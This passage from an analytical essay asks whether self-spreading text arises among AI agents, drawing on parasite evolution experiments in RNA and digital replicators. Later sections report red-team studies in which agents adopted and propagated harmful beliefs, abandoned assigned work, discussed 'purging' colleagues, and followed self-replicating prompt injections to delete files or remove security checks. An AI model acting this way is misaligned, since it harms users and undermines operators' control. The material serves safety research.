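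The argument also fails if no small deletion can separate the tag from the instructions. Yitzhak Pilpel, one of the paper's reviewers, suggested that a genome might achieve this without any disadvantage by placing the tag inside the instructions. The authors replied that overlap isn't enough, since full protection requires the two to coincide completely. The argument also assumes that small changes to the tag usually produce another working tag. If working tags were rare and isolated, there might be no laxer mutant to outcompete a careful host.

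The sharpest criticism came from another reviewer, Eric van Nimwegen, whose report appears with the paper. He accepted the evolutionary argument but thought its appeal to physics was wrong. The authors had used Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase information, to show that defence always requires some energy. Van Nimwegen answered that living things use energy whenever they copy themselves and that there is no reason to think evolution minimises this. He added that the bacterium *E. coli* makes an error in only about one of every thousand copies of its genome, so accuracy can't be very demanding. The authors defended the physics but changed "thermodynamic" to "evolutionary" in their title and said they were not claiming a mathematical proof.

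He also imagined a stable mixture in which some hosts have perfect defences and parasites live off the others. The authors saw no evidence that this was plausible. Even in such a mixture, the population as a whole would still have parasites.

*Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) still makes the strong claim despite the criticism. It states that parasites "inevitably emerge and persist", and that reaching a parasite-free state would take an infinite amount of energy. The energy claim may be true of a defence that must catch every parasite, but hosts can get rid of parasites just by keeping their copying rate below the rate at which they disappear, which is how the simulated cells cleared theirs.

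### The price of exchanging genes

Koonin and colleagues give another reason why microbes don't shut parasites out completely. Microbes pick up genes from one another and from the remains of dead cells, and parasitic DNA arrives by the same routes, so blocking the parasites would also block useful genes.

Microbes seem to need those genes because of Muller's ratchet. In a population that only copies itself, slightly harmful mutations build up by chance. Once the last cell without a particular mutation has died, the population can't easily get the undamaged gene back. According to *Horizontal gene transfer*, lower mutation rates can slow this decline, but only genes from outside can stop it. *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* notes that bacteria living sealed inside other organisms tend to have shrunken genomes, as this account predicts. If escaping the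 ratchet takes enough gene exchange to sustain parasites, microbes can't avoid both.

Whether DNA uptake is enough to sustain a parasite depends on how harmful the parasite is. In *Slightly beneficial genes are retained by bacteria evolving DNA uptake*, van Dijk, Hogeweg and colleagues (2020) give the condition for a gene to persist in a well-mixed population: h > l − b, where h is the rate at which cells take up DNA, l is the rate at which they lose the gene, and b is the gene's benefit to growth. A parasite has a negative b, so h must exceed l by more than the harm the parasite does to growth.

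Suppose cells lose genes at a rate of 0.02. A useful gene that raises its host's growth rate by 0.0175 persists at any uptake rate above 0.0025, while a parasite that lowers it by 0.01 needs an uptake rate above 0.03. A rate in between would therefore keep only the useful gene, but it would leave many cells without that gene. With one of the growth penalties for uptake that van Dijk and colleagues used, their equations imply that a population without parasites grows fastest at an uptake rate of about 0.042. At that rate the parasite can persist too, but one that lowers growth by 0.03 can't, because it would need a rate above 0.05.

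The team then let uptake evolve in a simulated population of cells on a surface. Mild parasites became very common, and uptake fell from about 0.05 to about 0.04 but did not disappear. Parasites that did more harm than the useful gene did good survived at low numbers, because cells in patches without them evolved higher uptake again. The cells eliminated very harmful parasites. So gene exchange helps some parasites persist, but not very harmful ones.

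Researchers also disagree about whether microbes exchange genes because they need to. The model in *The advantages and disadvantages of horizontal gene transfer* predicts that organisms will evolve towards low rates of exchange. The paper suggests that exchange continues partly because viruses and other mobile elements force their way into cells, and partly because cells take up DNA as food or as a template for repairs. If so, the amount of exchange today doesn't show how much microbes need to avoid decay, and the link between useful genes and parasites is weaker than Koonin and colleagues suppose.

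### How often outbreaks start

The equations for hosts and parasites treat populations as continuous quantities, so in them any parasite with an advantage is certain to spread. A real parasite starts as a single copy, which may vanish before anything passes it on. The expected number of outbreaks in a year is therefore the number of new potential parasites multiplied by the chance that each one spreads.

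That chance depends on the reproduction number, R, the average number of new hosts to which one host passes the pattern. Call the chance of taking off q, so that the chance of dying out is 1 − q. A pattern dies out only if every line of copies that its first host starts also dies out. If the first host passes it to k others, that happens with probability (1 − q)^k. The number k varies by luck around its average, R. When passing the pattern on is a matter of many small independent chances, k follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and averaging (1 − q)^k over it gives

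1 − q = exp(−Rq).

Francis Galton, who raised the objection about borrowed customs, posed an early version of this problem in the 1870s when he asked how likely a family name was to die out.

For R = 1.5 the solution is q = 0.58, so 100 candidates a year would produce about 58 outbreaks. For R = 1.1 they would produce about 18. If R is 1 or less, the only solution is q = 0, so no candidate takes off. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any actual AI ecosystem.

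The chance that a pattern takes off also depends on how evenly hosts pass it on. If each host instead passes it on at a steady rate but stops at a random moment, a few hosts carry on for much longer than the rest, and the chance falls to 1 − 1/R for the same average R.

| R | Outbreaks per 100 candidates, Poisson case | Outbreaks per 100 candidates, hosts stop at random times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
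| 1.1 | 18 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 33 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 |

In both cases, lowering R from 1.5 to 1.1 prevents about seven in ten outbreaks, and lowering it a little further prevents them all. Halving the number of candidates only halves the number of outbreaks.

Even when R is below 1, each candidate reaches an average of 1/(1 − R) hosts, including the first, before it dies out. At R = 0.9 that is ten hosts, so 100 candidates a year would reach about a thousand hosts without an outbreak.

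If a company finds one outbreak and deletes every copy, it ends that outbreak but changes neither factor in the formula. The same number of new candidates will appear next year, each with the same chance of taking off. The exception is a lineage that was itself the source of many candidates, because deleting it also removes its future variants. In the simulation described in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, this was rarely the case, because nearly all new parasites were mutated offspring of the hosts. When the hosts evolved a good defence against the existing parasites, new parasites arose from the hosts and replaced the old ones.

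People could take a long time to notice that a removal had changed nothing. An ecosystem that averages two candidates a year, with R at 1.1 in the Poisson case, would have about 0.35 outbreaks a year, so about 70% of years would pass without one even if nobody had removed anything.

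## Do parasites return when evolution is rerun?

Experiments can show how often parasites appear, at least among very simple replicators. Equations can't show this, though they can describe how a parasite spreads once it exists. In these experiments, a researcher starts a population without parasites and lets it copy itself. Parasites have appeared within hours in RNA, and almost at once in some kinds of self-copying program. How reliably they appear is less clear, because the longest and most informative RNA experiment that began without parasites is a single run.

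### RNA in test tubes and droplets

In the late 1960s Sol Spiegelman put the RNA genome of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a test tube with building blocks and the virus's replicase, the enzyme that copies its RNA. He repeatedly moved a little of the RNA into fresh tubes. As Chang Liu recounts in *Protein engineering* (2026), the RNA quickly shrank to a molecule that multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor. In nature the virus needs its genes, partly to make the replicase. Because Spiegelman supplied the replicase, a molecule that lost those genes could still multiply, and it took less time to copy. The shortened RNA wasn't a parasite, because no other RNA in the tube was making the enzyme it used.

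Norikazu Ichihashi and his colleagues in Japan built a system in which the RNA does carry the gene for the main part of the enzyme, Qβ replicase. This host RNA is about 2,040 nucleotides (RNA's building blocks) long. Protein-making machinery from the bacterium *E. coli*, supplied in the mixture, reads the gene and produces the enzyme, which then copies the RNA. A copying error can delete the gene, leaving a parasite of about 220 nucleotides that depends on the hosts' enzyme and multiplies much faster than they do.

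In *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system*, Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues (2016) started with only host RNA. They let the RNA copy itself for five hours, moved a fifth of the mixture into fresh ingredients, and repeated the process. They ran the experiment once in an ordinary test tube and once in microscopic water droplets suspended in oil, which they stirred hard between rounds to mix the droplets' contents.

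Parasites appeared in both the test tube and the droplets after 5 to 10 hours and soon outnumbered hosts by about 100 to one. In the test tube, hosts and parasites then dwindled until neither was detectable, and neither reappeared in five more rounds. In the droplets, both also became scarce, but they recovered after about 45 hours and then kept rising and falling. As in the models of compartments, when RNA is scarce, many hosts end up by chance in droplets without a parasite. If droplets hold 0.25 parasites on average, the chance that a droplet has none is e^(−0.25), or about 78%.

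The droplet experiment ran for 43 rounds, or 215 hours, and by the end the hosts had become resistant to the parasites. When the team mixed hosts with 100 times as many parasites, the original host hardly multiplied, while the evolved host produced about as much new RNA as the parasites did. The difference came mostly from the enzyme. The evolved enzyme was 74 times less efficient than the original at copying its own host, but 2,100 times less efficient at copying the parasite.

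### New parasites from resistant hosts

Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, continued the same run to 120 rounds, or 600 hours. The parasites persisted despite resistance, and in the later rounds two new types joined the original one (parasite-α). Parasite-β was about 1,070 nucleotides long and parasite-γ about 510.

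The team then put hosts and parasites from different rounds together and measured how much each multiplied in three hours. With an early parasite-α, the original host less than doubled, while the parasite increased about 200-fold. The dominant host of round 99 increased about 700-fold and almost completely kept that parasite from multiplying. But parasite-β, from the same round as this host, increased 20-fold alongside it. Parasite-β less than doubled with the dominant host of round 115, while parasite-γ increased up to 20-fold with that host.

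Furubayashi and colleagues suggest that the enzyme had evolved to preferentially copy RNA with a particular recognition site, which parasite-α lacked. The new parasites kept part of that site, which made them longer and so slower to copy, but the enzyme recognized them.

Parasite-β and parasite-γ almost certainly split off from hosts recently. Some copies of each matched common hosts of the same round at every position the team compared, apart from the missing stretch, and those hosts carried mutations that hadn't existed when the experiment began. The same evidence suggests that one version of parasite-α in round 94 also had a new origin. Counting the first parasite, parasites arose at least four times in a single run. The original parasite-α lineage survived throughout and accumulated mutations that the hosts never had. Destroying every copy of that lineage halfway through would probably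 not have kept the population free of parasites for long, because the hosts kept producing new ones.

The origin of the first parasite is harder to trace. Some of the parasites that Bansho and colleagues sequenced were identical to s222, a short RNA that often appears in these experiments. Hosts may keep producing the same parasite, or s222 may have got in from elsewhere in the laboratory. Bansho and colleagues think the hosts probably produced it, partly because parasites appear only when host RNA is present. But a contaminant that needed the host's enzyme to replicate would also appear only when host RNA is present.

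Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022), in *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, extended the run to 240 rounds. For most of that time, one lineage after another dominated and then became rare. In roughly the last 50 rounds, three host lineages and two parasite lineages coexisted fairly stably. One host's enzyme could copy all five. One parasite depended entirely on that host, while the other could use any of the three hosts' enzymes, though less efficiently.

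They also came closer to a rerun by taking the population from round 76 and running it forward twice more, for 164 rounds each time. Both times the RNA again diversified into several coexisting hosts and parasites, although the mutations were different. This is good evidence that the later history is repeatable, but weaker evidence about the origin of parasites, because both reruns started from a population that had lived with parasites for most of 76 rounds. Parasites were below the detection limit around round 76 but may still have been present.

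Yukawa and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evolution toward extinction in a molecular host-parasite system*, got a different result using a machine that diluted the droplets more often and ran for 5,000 hours. Diversity fell, and in the later stages the RNA frequently died out. The team attributes the loss of diversity mainly to the shorter time that RNA had to copy itself between dilutions, and the extinctions to highly competitive parasites and the spread of hosts that copied themselves poorly. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Shows Environmental Mixing Drives Primitive RNA to Extinction* (2026) adds that the machine stirred the droplets continuously, whereas the earlier experiments mixed them every five hours, and that the new experiment began with RNA from the earlier work. The new experiment therefore tested how hosts and parasites fare together rather than whether parasites arise.

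Mixing doesn't have to be fatal if new hosts come from outside. Influenza viruses also produce defective versions of themselves, which can multiply only in cells that a complete virus has infected too. *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles* describes well-stirred tanks to which a pump keeps adding fresh cells. In one tank, the virus and its defective versions rose and fell in regular cycles. AI ecosystems resemble that tank more than the closed test tube, because companies keep adding new models.

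### Programs that copy themselves

In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs share one memory and compete for processor time. He wrote the first program by hand, and later programs arose from it through random mutation. This ancestor, which was 80 instructions long, repeatedly found its own beginning and end, reserved space for an offspring, copied itself there and set the offspring running. Ray (1995) explains that 48 of the 80 instructions did nothing when they ran. They formed patterns that marked places in the code, so that the program could find its copying routine by searching for a matching pattern.

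That arrangement let a program that had lost its own copying routine find the same pattern in a neighbour's code and use the neighbour's routine instead. Ray hadn't planned for this. He told the University of Delaware's *Messenger* (1992) that he "had no idea" Tierra would produce such variety, which included parasites, hosts immune to them, and hyper-parasites that stole energy. Some of the parasites did their hosts no harm and would be better called commensals. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) also lists parasitism and symbiosis among the behaviours that followed from the hand-written ancestor. These sources describe what evolved but don't give counts over many runs, so they show that parasites can arise unaided in Tierra but not how often they do.

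Avida, a later system, also starts from a hand-written ancestor. It gives each program private memory and rewards it for solving logic problems (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Red Queen*). Because memory is private, a program that loses its copying code can't simply run its neighbour's. Researchers who study parasites in Avida have generally added the parasites by hand and given them a way to take a host's running time. These studies can show how parasites affect their hosts, but not whether parasites would have appeared on their own.

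*Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* gives a better count, from 20 runs of a simulation called Stringmol. Programs in Stringmol copy whichever program they bind to, much as the replicase copies whatever RNA it recognises. Each run started with copies of one hand-written program on a grid where programs could bind only to their neighbours. Short parasites arose almost immediately. The programs died out in 12 runs and were still present after two million time steps in the other 8.

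Hosts in the surviving runs evolved some odd defences. In one, a host wasted time by overwriting itself with an identical copy before copying its partner. If a host takes 60 steps to copy and a parasite takes 20, parasites multiply three times as fast. Adding 60 steps to every copy raises the figures to 120 and 80, so parasites multiply only one and a half times as fast. In another defence, a host copied its partner only if the partner had the code to hand control back. The paper lists both defences among the features common to all runs, presumably the eight that lasted.

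In one run that the paper follows closely, the passwords became so elaborate that only 323 of 5,671 reactions, or about 6%, involved a parasite. Hosts then gained little from their defences, so simpler hosts replaced them and parasites increased again. Koonin and colleagues predicted this return when they argued that no population stays free of parasites, although the parasites in this run had never completely disappeared.

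### Copiers from random code

Each of these systems began with something that could already copy itself or others of its kind. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying programs would arise without a designer or any reward for copying. They filled a "soup" with about 131,000 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. In each step, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program that could rewrite itself, and split it in two again.

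The outcome depended heavily on the programming language. In BFF, an extension of the minimal language Brainfuck, self-copiers took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. In a version of Forth, they took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, they never appeared, even after billions of executions.

The likely reason is that self-copiers have to be longer in SUBLEQ. In the Forth version, a self-copier can be one byte long. The shortest that the team could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes, or 25 in a variant designed to make self-copying easier. A random string has about one chance in 10^60 of matching any particular 25-byte sequence. Other sequences would also work, so the true odds are better than that, but evidently still too low. When the team added a hand-written self-copier to SUBLEQ, it often took over, so self-copiers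 can survive there once they exist.

These are origins of replicators, not parasites. *Computational Life* describes self-copiers competing and replacing one another but doesn't count parasites. It also reports that a single working self-copier placed in a fresh BFF soup took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. Often another program overwrote it first.

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, revised part of this account. *Computational Life* had concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite one another, but its method detected a self-copier only after it had taken over. The follow-up, which shares two authors with the original, uses a test that detects one as soon as it appears. An interacting soup went through about 5 million programs, on average, before it produced a self-copier. Generating random strings took about 29 million, but only 450,000 when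 working instructions made up half of each string on average, and 94,000 when one more useful byte was also made common. Interaction between programs was therefore no better than random generation with a well-chosen mix of bytes, and changing that mix alone cut the number of random strings needed about 300-fold.

The team also limited how far programs could build on pieces assembled by earlier copying. Self-copiers still appeared, a little more slowly under the tighter limits, but they no longer took over the soup. A restriction can therefore prevent outbreaks while doing little to stop new self-copiers from arising, and lifting it could bring the outbreaks back.

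### Ninety-six runs of Core War

If parasites return, they might take the same form each time or a different one. A study of competing programs offers some evidence on this, although the programs weren't parasites. Kumar and colleagues used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share a small memory, typically 8,000 cells, and try to make one another crash. They had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and revise warriors. Each round produced a new champion, evolved to beat all the earlier ones. The team ran this process 96 times, starting from a different human-written warrior each time.

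To compare the runs, the researchers set each champion against 317 human-written warriors and used its results as a profile of its behaviour. They also turned its source code into a list of numbers to measure how similar two programs were as text. Over the rounds, champions from different runs became more alike in behaviour but not in code. A warrior evolved against a single opponent beat or tied with only about 28% of human-written warriors on average, so a lineage that faces more and more opponents has to find tactics that work against almost anyone, and there may be few of those.

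The convergence was weak. It appeared when the runs were pooled but not in every individual run, and the fitted trend implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The same language model also wrote all the warriors, so its habits could have caused the convergence. If they did, though, one would expect the code to become more alike as well.

Fish antifreeze proteins similarly share a function but differ in their DNA sequences. If exploitative text evolves this way, patterns with separate origins should resemble each other much more in what they get people and models to do than in their wording. A search for the exact words of an old pattern would then miss most of the new ones.

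### What the runs had in common

| System | What researchers started with | Parasites | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA in a test tube | Hosts only | Arose in 5–10 hours, then everything died out | 1 |
| RNA in droplets | Hosts only | Arose in 5–10 hours and persisted | 1, with two more branching off at round 76 |
| Tierra | A hand-written self-copier | Arose unaided | No tally |
| Avida | A hand-written self-copier | Researchers generally put them in | No tally |
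| Stringmol | A hand-written copier | Arose almost at once | 20, of which 12 died out |
| BFF soup | Random code | Not counted, but self-copiers took over in 40% of runs | 1,000 |
| Core War | Human-written warriors | None, since researchers selected for winning | 96 |

Wherever parasites arose unaided, the conditions in Koonin and colleagues' argument were present. The copying machinery would copy genomes other than the one that encoded it, a small mutation could delete the instructions for the machinery but keep the part it recognised, and the shortened genome multiplied faster. Such mutations also had many chances to occur. The long RNA experiment started with about six billion host molecules, so a deletion that struck one copy in a billion would have turned up in the first round.

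Parasites may not appear if one of these conditions is missing. Before 2016, Ichihashi's group had run a similar RNA system for at least 128 rounds with few parasites, by keeping the concentration of host RNA as low as possible at the start of every round. The hosts in that experiment evolved to copy themselves faster. The original host in the later experiments came from round 128 of that work, and its descendants had parasites within two rounds once the group stopped holding their numbers down. Low density, rather than immunity, had therefore been protecting the hosts.

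Immunity may also be possible. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* mentions simulations of RNA with very high mutation rates, in which parasite lineages couldn't last. The hosts evolved sequences that no single mutation could turn into a parasite, and sometimes even several mutations couldn't. Koonin and colleagues doubted that such hosts could persist.

In the systems where parasites arose, the designers had made parasitism easy, mostly unintentionally. The two ends of Ichihashi's host RNA come from a small RNA that the replicase can already copy, with the replicase gene in between, so deleting the gene leaves roughly the original small RNA. Ray's searchable patterns likewise made parasitism easy for programs in Tierra. The experimenters also chose how often to dilute and stir, which in the RNA work determined whether five lineages coexisted or extinction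 recurred.

The small number of RNA runs also limits what we can conclude. Parasites arose in both of the runs that Bansho and colleagues started, so the chance of parasites arising in a run is at least 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. (If the chance were 22%, both runs would produce parasites about 5% of the time.) If parasites arose in all 20 Stringmol runs, as the paper's description suggests, the chance in that system is at least 86% by the same calculation. The chance for RNA is surely well above 22%, since the group had encountered parasites often enough to design an earlier experiment around avoiding them. But most of the evidence comes from one group, one enzyme and closely related hosts.

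The replicators in these experiments are also tiny, at 80 instructions, 64 bytes or 2,040 nucleotides, and their copying is mechanical. The replicase copies an RNA molecule regardless of what the molecule does. A language model can repeat almost any text it is given, so it is at least as open to copying foreign material as the replicase is. But it may also summarise the text, rewrite it or refuse to pass it on. Parasites in RNA and in Stringmol had an advantage because they were short, but length matters much less when a model can produce a page in seconds. An exploitative pattern would need some other advantage, such as being better at getting people or models to pass it on.

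## Can ideas spread themselves between language-model agents?

In experiments published in 2026, language-model agents picked up an idea from another agent, wrote it into their own files and passed it on to agents they met later. This shows that a self-spreading idea can keep going once it exists. But the researchers had bred these ideas to spread, so the experiments give little evidence of how often one would appear without anyone making it.

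Earlier studies had got text or images to spread between agents by simpler means. In Gu and colleagues' *Agent Smith* and Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*, both from 2024, they spread because the agents' storage saved them unchanged. In 2025 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues spread malicious instructions among agents in a simulated chemical plant, though the agents had very few tools. Papadopoulos and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would pass on an idea because another agent had persuaded them to.

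### Six agents and a coding project

The first of their two settings resembles a small software team. Six agents share a computer, take jobs from a queue, send each other messages and keep notes in memory files. Before each trial, the researchers gave one agent different instructions, which described a belief and urged the agent to spread it. They also removed all its tools except messaging, so it could influence the others only by writing to them. Every agent then had 30 turns.

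Two of the beliefs were mostly harmless: concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems. The harmful ones were that AI should dominate humans and that one country should dominate the world. (The country was China, the United States or Germany, depending on the trial.)

At the end, the researchers told the other five agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them a last turn to write down what mattered to them. Another language model scored the notes from 0 to 3. Only a 3, given to notes that clearly promoted the belief, counted as infection. The team also tried judging the full record of each trial and questioning agents afterwards, but found those methods noisy.

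Harmless beliefs spread among agents on every model the team tested, though DeepSeek V3.2 was a partial exception because its agents didn't record the AI-welfare belief in their notes. The team attributes this mainly to a lack of skill, not resistance. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

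Even a harmless belief could take over a project. In one trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents wrote code for interpreting whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. In a trial of the AI-supremacy belief, Gemini agents dropped their tasks to work for "liberation". With both harmful beliefs, agents often discussed converting or "purging" colleagues who hadn't joined, and some of these discussions were between agents that had started without the belief. More drastic steps were rare. In one trial out of 20, an agent sent a command to the cloud service that its computer ran on.

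This setting is weaker evidence of self-spreading than it looks, because the first agent could write to all five of the others and did much of the spreading itself. The team tested whether converted agents would convert others by letting the first agent write to only one agent, which could write to the rest. Far fewer agents adopted the beliefs in this arrangement because the beliefs usually didn't spread past that intermediary, though in some trials it did convert others.

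### A chain of brief meetings

The second setting tests directly for copies of copies. Agents meet in pairs, and each has its own computer and an instruction file that it reads when it starts up and can edit. The file normally starts with the default text from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. Each agent gets ten turns, and the two can exchange messages or ignore each other. The researchers then erase the context, so an agent keeps only what it has written to a file.

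The first agent starts with the pattern in its instruction file and meets several fresh agents in parallel sessions. A language model then examines each fresh agent's files. An agent counts as infected if its files contain both the pattern and directions likely to make the agent pass it on. Infected agents become the carriers for the next hop, which they start with no memory of the earlier meeting, and each meets a new set of fresh agents.

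The team fixed the total number of meetings per hop because the number of sessions would soon become unmanageable if every carrier met several agents. With ten meetings and two carriers, each carrier has five. The experiment therefore measures the chance of infection per meeting, *p*, rather than the size of an outbreak. If *p* is 0.5, a pattern passed along a single line of agents has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving ten hops. Holding ten independent meetings at every hop reduces the chance that the pattern dies out at any given hop from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 1,000.

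The reproduction number, R, is *p* times the number of fresh agents that a carrier meets. A pattern can therefore spread through a large network if each carrier meets more than 1/*p* fresh agents.

As well as beliefs, the team tested "action" patterns, which ask an agent to do something specific and pass the request on. The four actions were leaving an advertisement in a file, quietly altering a programming tool, deleting a user's files, and installing software from an unknown source. The first agent infected 61% of the agents it met. Later carriers infected about 50% on average, so each would need to meet more than two new agents for the pattern to grow. The rate dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed roughly level.

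The reasons agents failed to spread the pattern changed along the chain. When the first agent failed, it was nearly always because the other agent declined (38% of all meetings, against 1% in which the first agent didn't try properly). Later carriers failed more often because they never raised the subject or otherwise didn't spread it (about 28% of meetings) than because the other agent declined (about 21%). A pattern keeps spreading in this setting only if an agent accepts it and then, after forgetting the conversation, raises it with a stranger.

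The team calculated its error bars by treating each hop's result as a fixed starting point for the next, so whole chains rerun from the start would probably vary more than the bars indicate.

### Which models resisted

| Model | AI welfare, coding project | AI supremacy, coding project | Action patterns, chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Adopted | Adopted | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adopted | Resisted | Spread |
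| GPT-5.4 | Adopted | Resisted | Spread about as well as with Haiku |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Adopted | Resisted | Resisted |

Harmful content generally spread less well than harmless content, but a model's response to one kind of harm didn't predict its response to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 never passed on a harmful ideology in either setting, but it did pass on the patterns that deleted files or installed unknown software, perhaps because the harm was less obvious. A fifth action pattern, for stealing secrets, failed completely with Haiku despite several attempts but had some success with Gemini 3 Flash.

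Capability alone didn't predict resistance either. In the chain, GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as Haiku, a weaker model, although the coding project had suggested that more capable models might be harder to infect, at least with harmful beliefs.

Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the pattern even when the researchers made it the first carrier. It removed the pattern from its own instructions and warned the agent it was supposed to infect. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its instruction file was blank. Both models objected to self-copying, whatever the content. Such objections may predict resistance better than general ability does, but the evidence comes from only two models.

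The team bred its patterns on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so other models may look resistant partly because nobody tailored a pattern to them. This doesn't explain Sonnet's resistance, since the team tried and failed to breed harmless action patterns on Sonnet. It also doesn't explain Haiku's resistance to harmful ideologies, since the team tried to breed those on Haiku too.

In the chain, agents with a blank instruction file and no task were the easiest to infect, and agents with coding tasks were harder. The tasks mostly worked by distracting carriers, which found unfinished work in their files when they next ran and failed to pass the pattern on. They didn't make agents more sceptical. Giving an agent a personality didn't protect it against action patterns either. One agent with a pirate persona accepted the unknown software while staying in character.

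The coding project appears to conflict with this, since all its clean agents had work to do and many abandoned it. The difference may be that the first agent there had no tasks and no tools except messaging, so nothing could distract it. A busy team may be fairly easy to infect if one member does nothing but recruit.

### When the message changes but keeps spreading

The beliefs bred for the coding project did poorly in the chain. Some kept spreading, but often only a small or distorted part of the message survived. The researchers therefore bred new versions in the chain itself and ran them for up to ten hops. They tested whether carriers still held the original belief by asking questions designed to bring it out and having a language model score the answers from 0 to 2.

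Some of the new versions kept their ideology mostly intact over many hops, but others lost it, including several that had done well while the team was breeding them. Infection rates for these versions didn't fall as the ideology faded, so agents were still recruiting one another, but to something other than the original ideology.

In one chain, a pattern about the rights of AI systems lost the part about rights and became a custom of treating the next agent as real and asking it to do the same. A claim about American dominance became a remark about the kind of computer the agents ran on. In another chain, the idea of AI supremacy blended with the default instruction file until the agents described themselves as resourceful and waiting for humans to give them goals.

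Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for this drift. Agents, especially Haiku, were often reluctant to overwrite the default instructions, so the new material mixed with the old. They also retold the message in their own words, usually in a form that agents found easier to accept. Exact copying preserved content much better, as it does for genes. The action patterns still picked up some changes, and in longer runs the team found some evidence that selection was adapting them.

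An appendix to the study defines infection by an ideology more strictly, requiring an agent's answers to average at least 1. The study's finding that infection continued while ideology faded holds only under the looser definition, which counts an agent as infected if its files were likely to make it pass something on. Under the stricter definition, many of the drifted patterns would have died out.

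Drift makes origins harder to count. Someone who saw the late versions of two chains might find an odd custom about recognising other minds and a dull note about computer hardware, with no reason to connect either to the belief it came from. Patterns with separate origins could also be wrongly connected, if retelling pushes different messages towards whatever agents find acceptable and so makes them more alike as they spread.

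### Bred patterns and accidental ones

The study helps to show how likely a new pattern is to spread once introduced, but only for patterns already selected for spreading well. One language model wrote and revised the texts, and the researchers kept those that spread best, then placed the winner in the first agent by hand. The study doesn't measure how often agents left to themselves would produce something comparable. Such agents could be like the SUBLEQ soup in *Computational Life*, where a self-copier often took over after the team added one, but none arose unaided.

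The difficulty of making a pattern deliberately gives some hint of how likely one is to arise by accident. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that making a pattern for a particular purpose takes a relatively large effort, with no guarantee of success, and patterns developed in one arrangement often failed in another. If such text is hard to find even with a search that rewards spreading, agents doing ordinary work should seldom produce it by chance. On the other hand, the search was simple, the team made little effort to tune it, and it had to find text that served a chosen purpose, whereas an accidental pattern could have any content. Agents in daily use also write vastly more text than the search did, so even a tiny chance per message might be enough to produce a pattern.

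The conditions in the chain also favoured spreading. Agents started with little to do and a partner already connected, and could talk for ten turns. Real agents may meet less often and have other material in their contexts. Long contexts could increase or reduce spread, but the team didn't generally test their effect. The team considers the present danger real but limited, partly because a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all spread, and partly because its methods failed to produce a successful pattern for a mock social network.

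The nearest equivalent of the RNA experiments would be to run many trials that start with only clean agents and count how often anything begins to spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues leave the study of spontaneously emerging patterns to future research.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

A prompt injection is text planted in an email, web page or file in the hope that an AI model will follow it as an instruction. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found injections that got a model to copy them into its own output (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). All the cases occurred in simulations, and OpenAI saw no effects outside them.

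The finding came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models so that the company could fix their weaknesses. OpenAI says GPT-Red works toward a goal by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. So whether it found self-copying by accident or was searching for it depends on its goal.

According to OpenAI's post, as quoted in Chinese translation by CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the training used the usual objectives for prompt injection and added a requirement that the injection get the model to repeat it in a publicly visible output. So OpenAI got copying in these experiments by making it an objective, much as Papadopoulos and colleagues did.

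In the simplest example, an email with hidden instructions led an agent to make a harmless change to its reply and include the instructions in it. Other injections first made the agent do damage, such as deleting a folder of reports or removing a security check. In the email and file examples, the attacker and the target were both versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In another example, set in the workplace messaging service Slack, both were GPT-5.5.

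In the Slack example, which the post calls "multi-hop", the hops were messages that a single agent read one after another. As Cross points out, none of the published examples follows an injection from one agent to a second and then a third. They show that the first step of copying works but don't provide an estimate of R. Unlike the agents in the chain of meetings, these agents followed instructions hidden in their work without having to be persuaded of an idea. A model that is hard to persuade might therefore still copy an injection.

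OpenAI said it published the finding because this type of attack was new. The 2024 studies had already shown prompts spreading between agents, so the new part may be that an automated attacker found such prompts against OpenAI's own models.

Two research groups reported self-copying text within about two months of each other. Both used searches that rewarded text for getting itself copied, so the results have a common cause and aren't clear examples of independent origins. They do suggest that such text isn't especially hard to find when the search rewards it.

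CBINEWS reports that OpenAI discovered the self-copying in June 2026, while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to withstand attacks, and Cross dates the discovery to June 27. Neither account establishes whether the first example appeared before or after OpenAI added copying to the objectives. If it appeared before, GPT-Red found self-copying while pursuing some other goal. That would be closer to an accidental origin, although GPT-Red was still built to invent attacks.

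## Have such patterns appeared in deployed AI without a designer?

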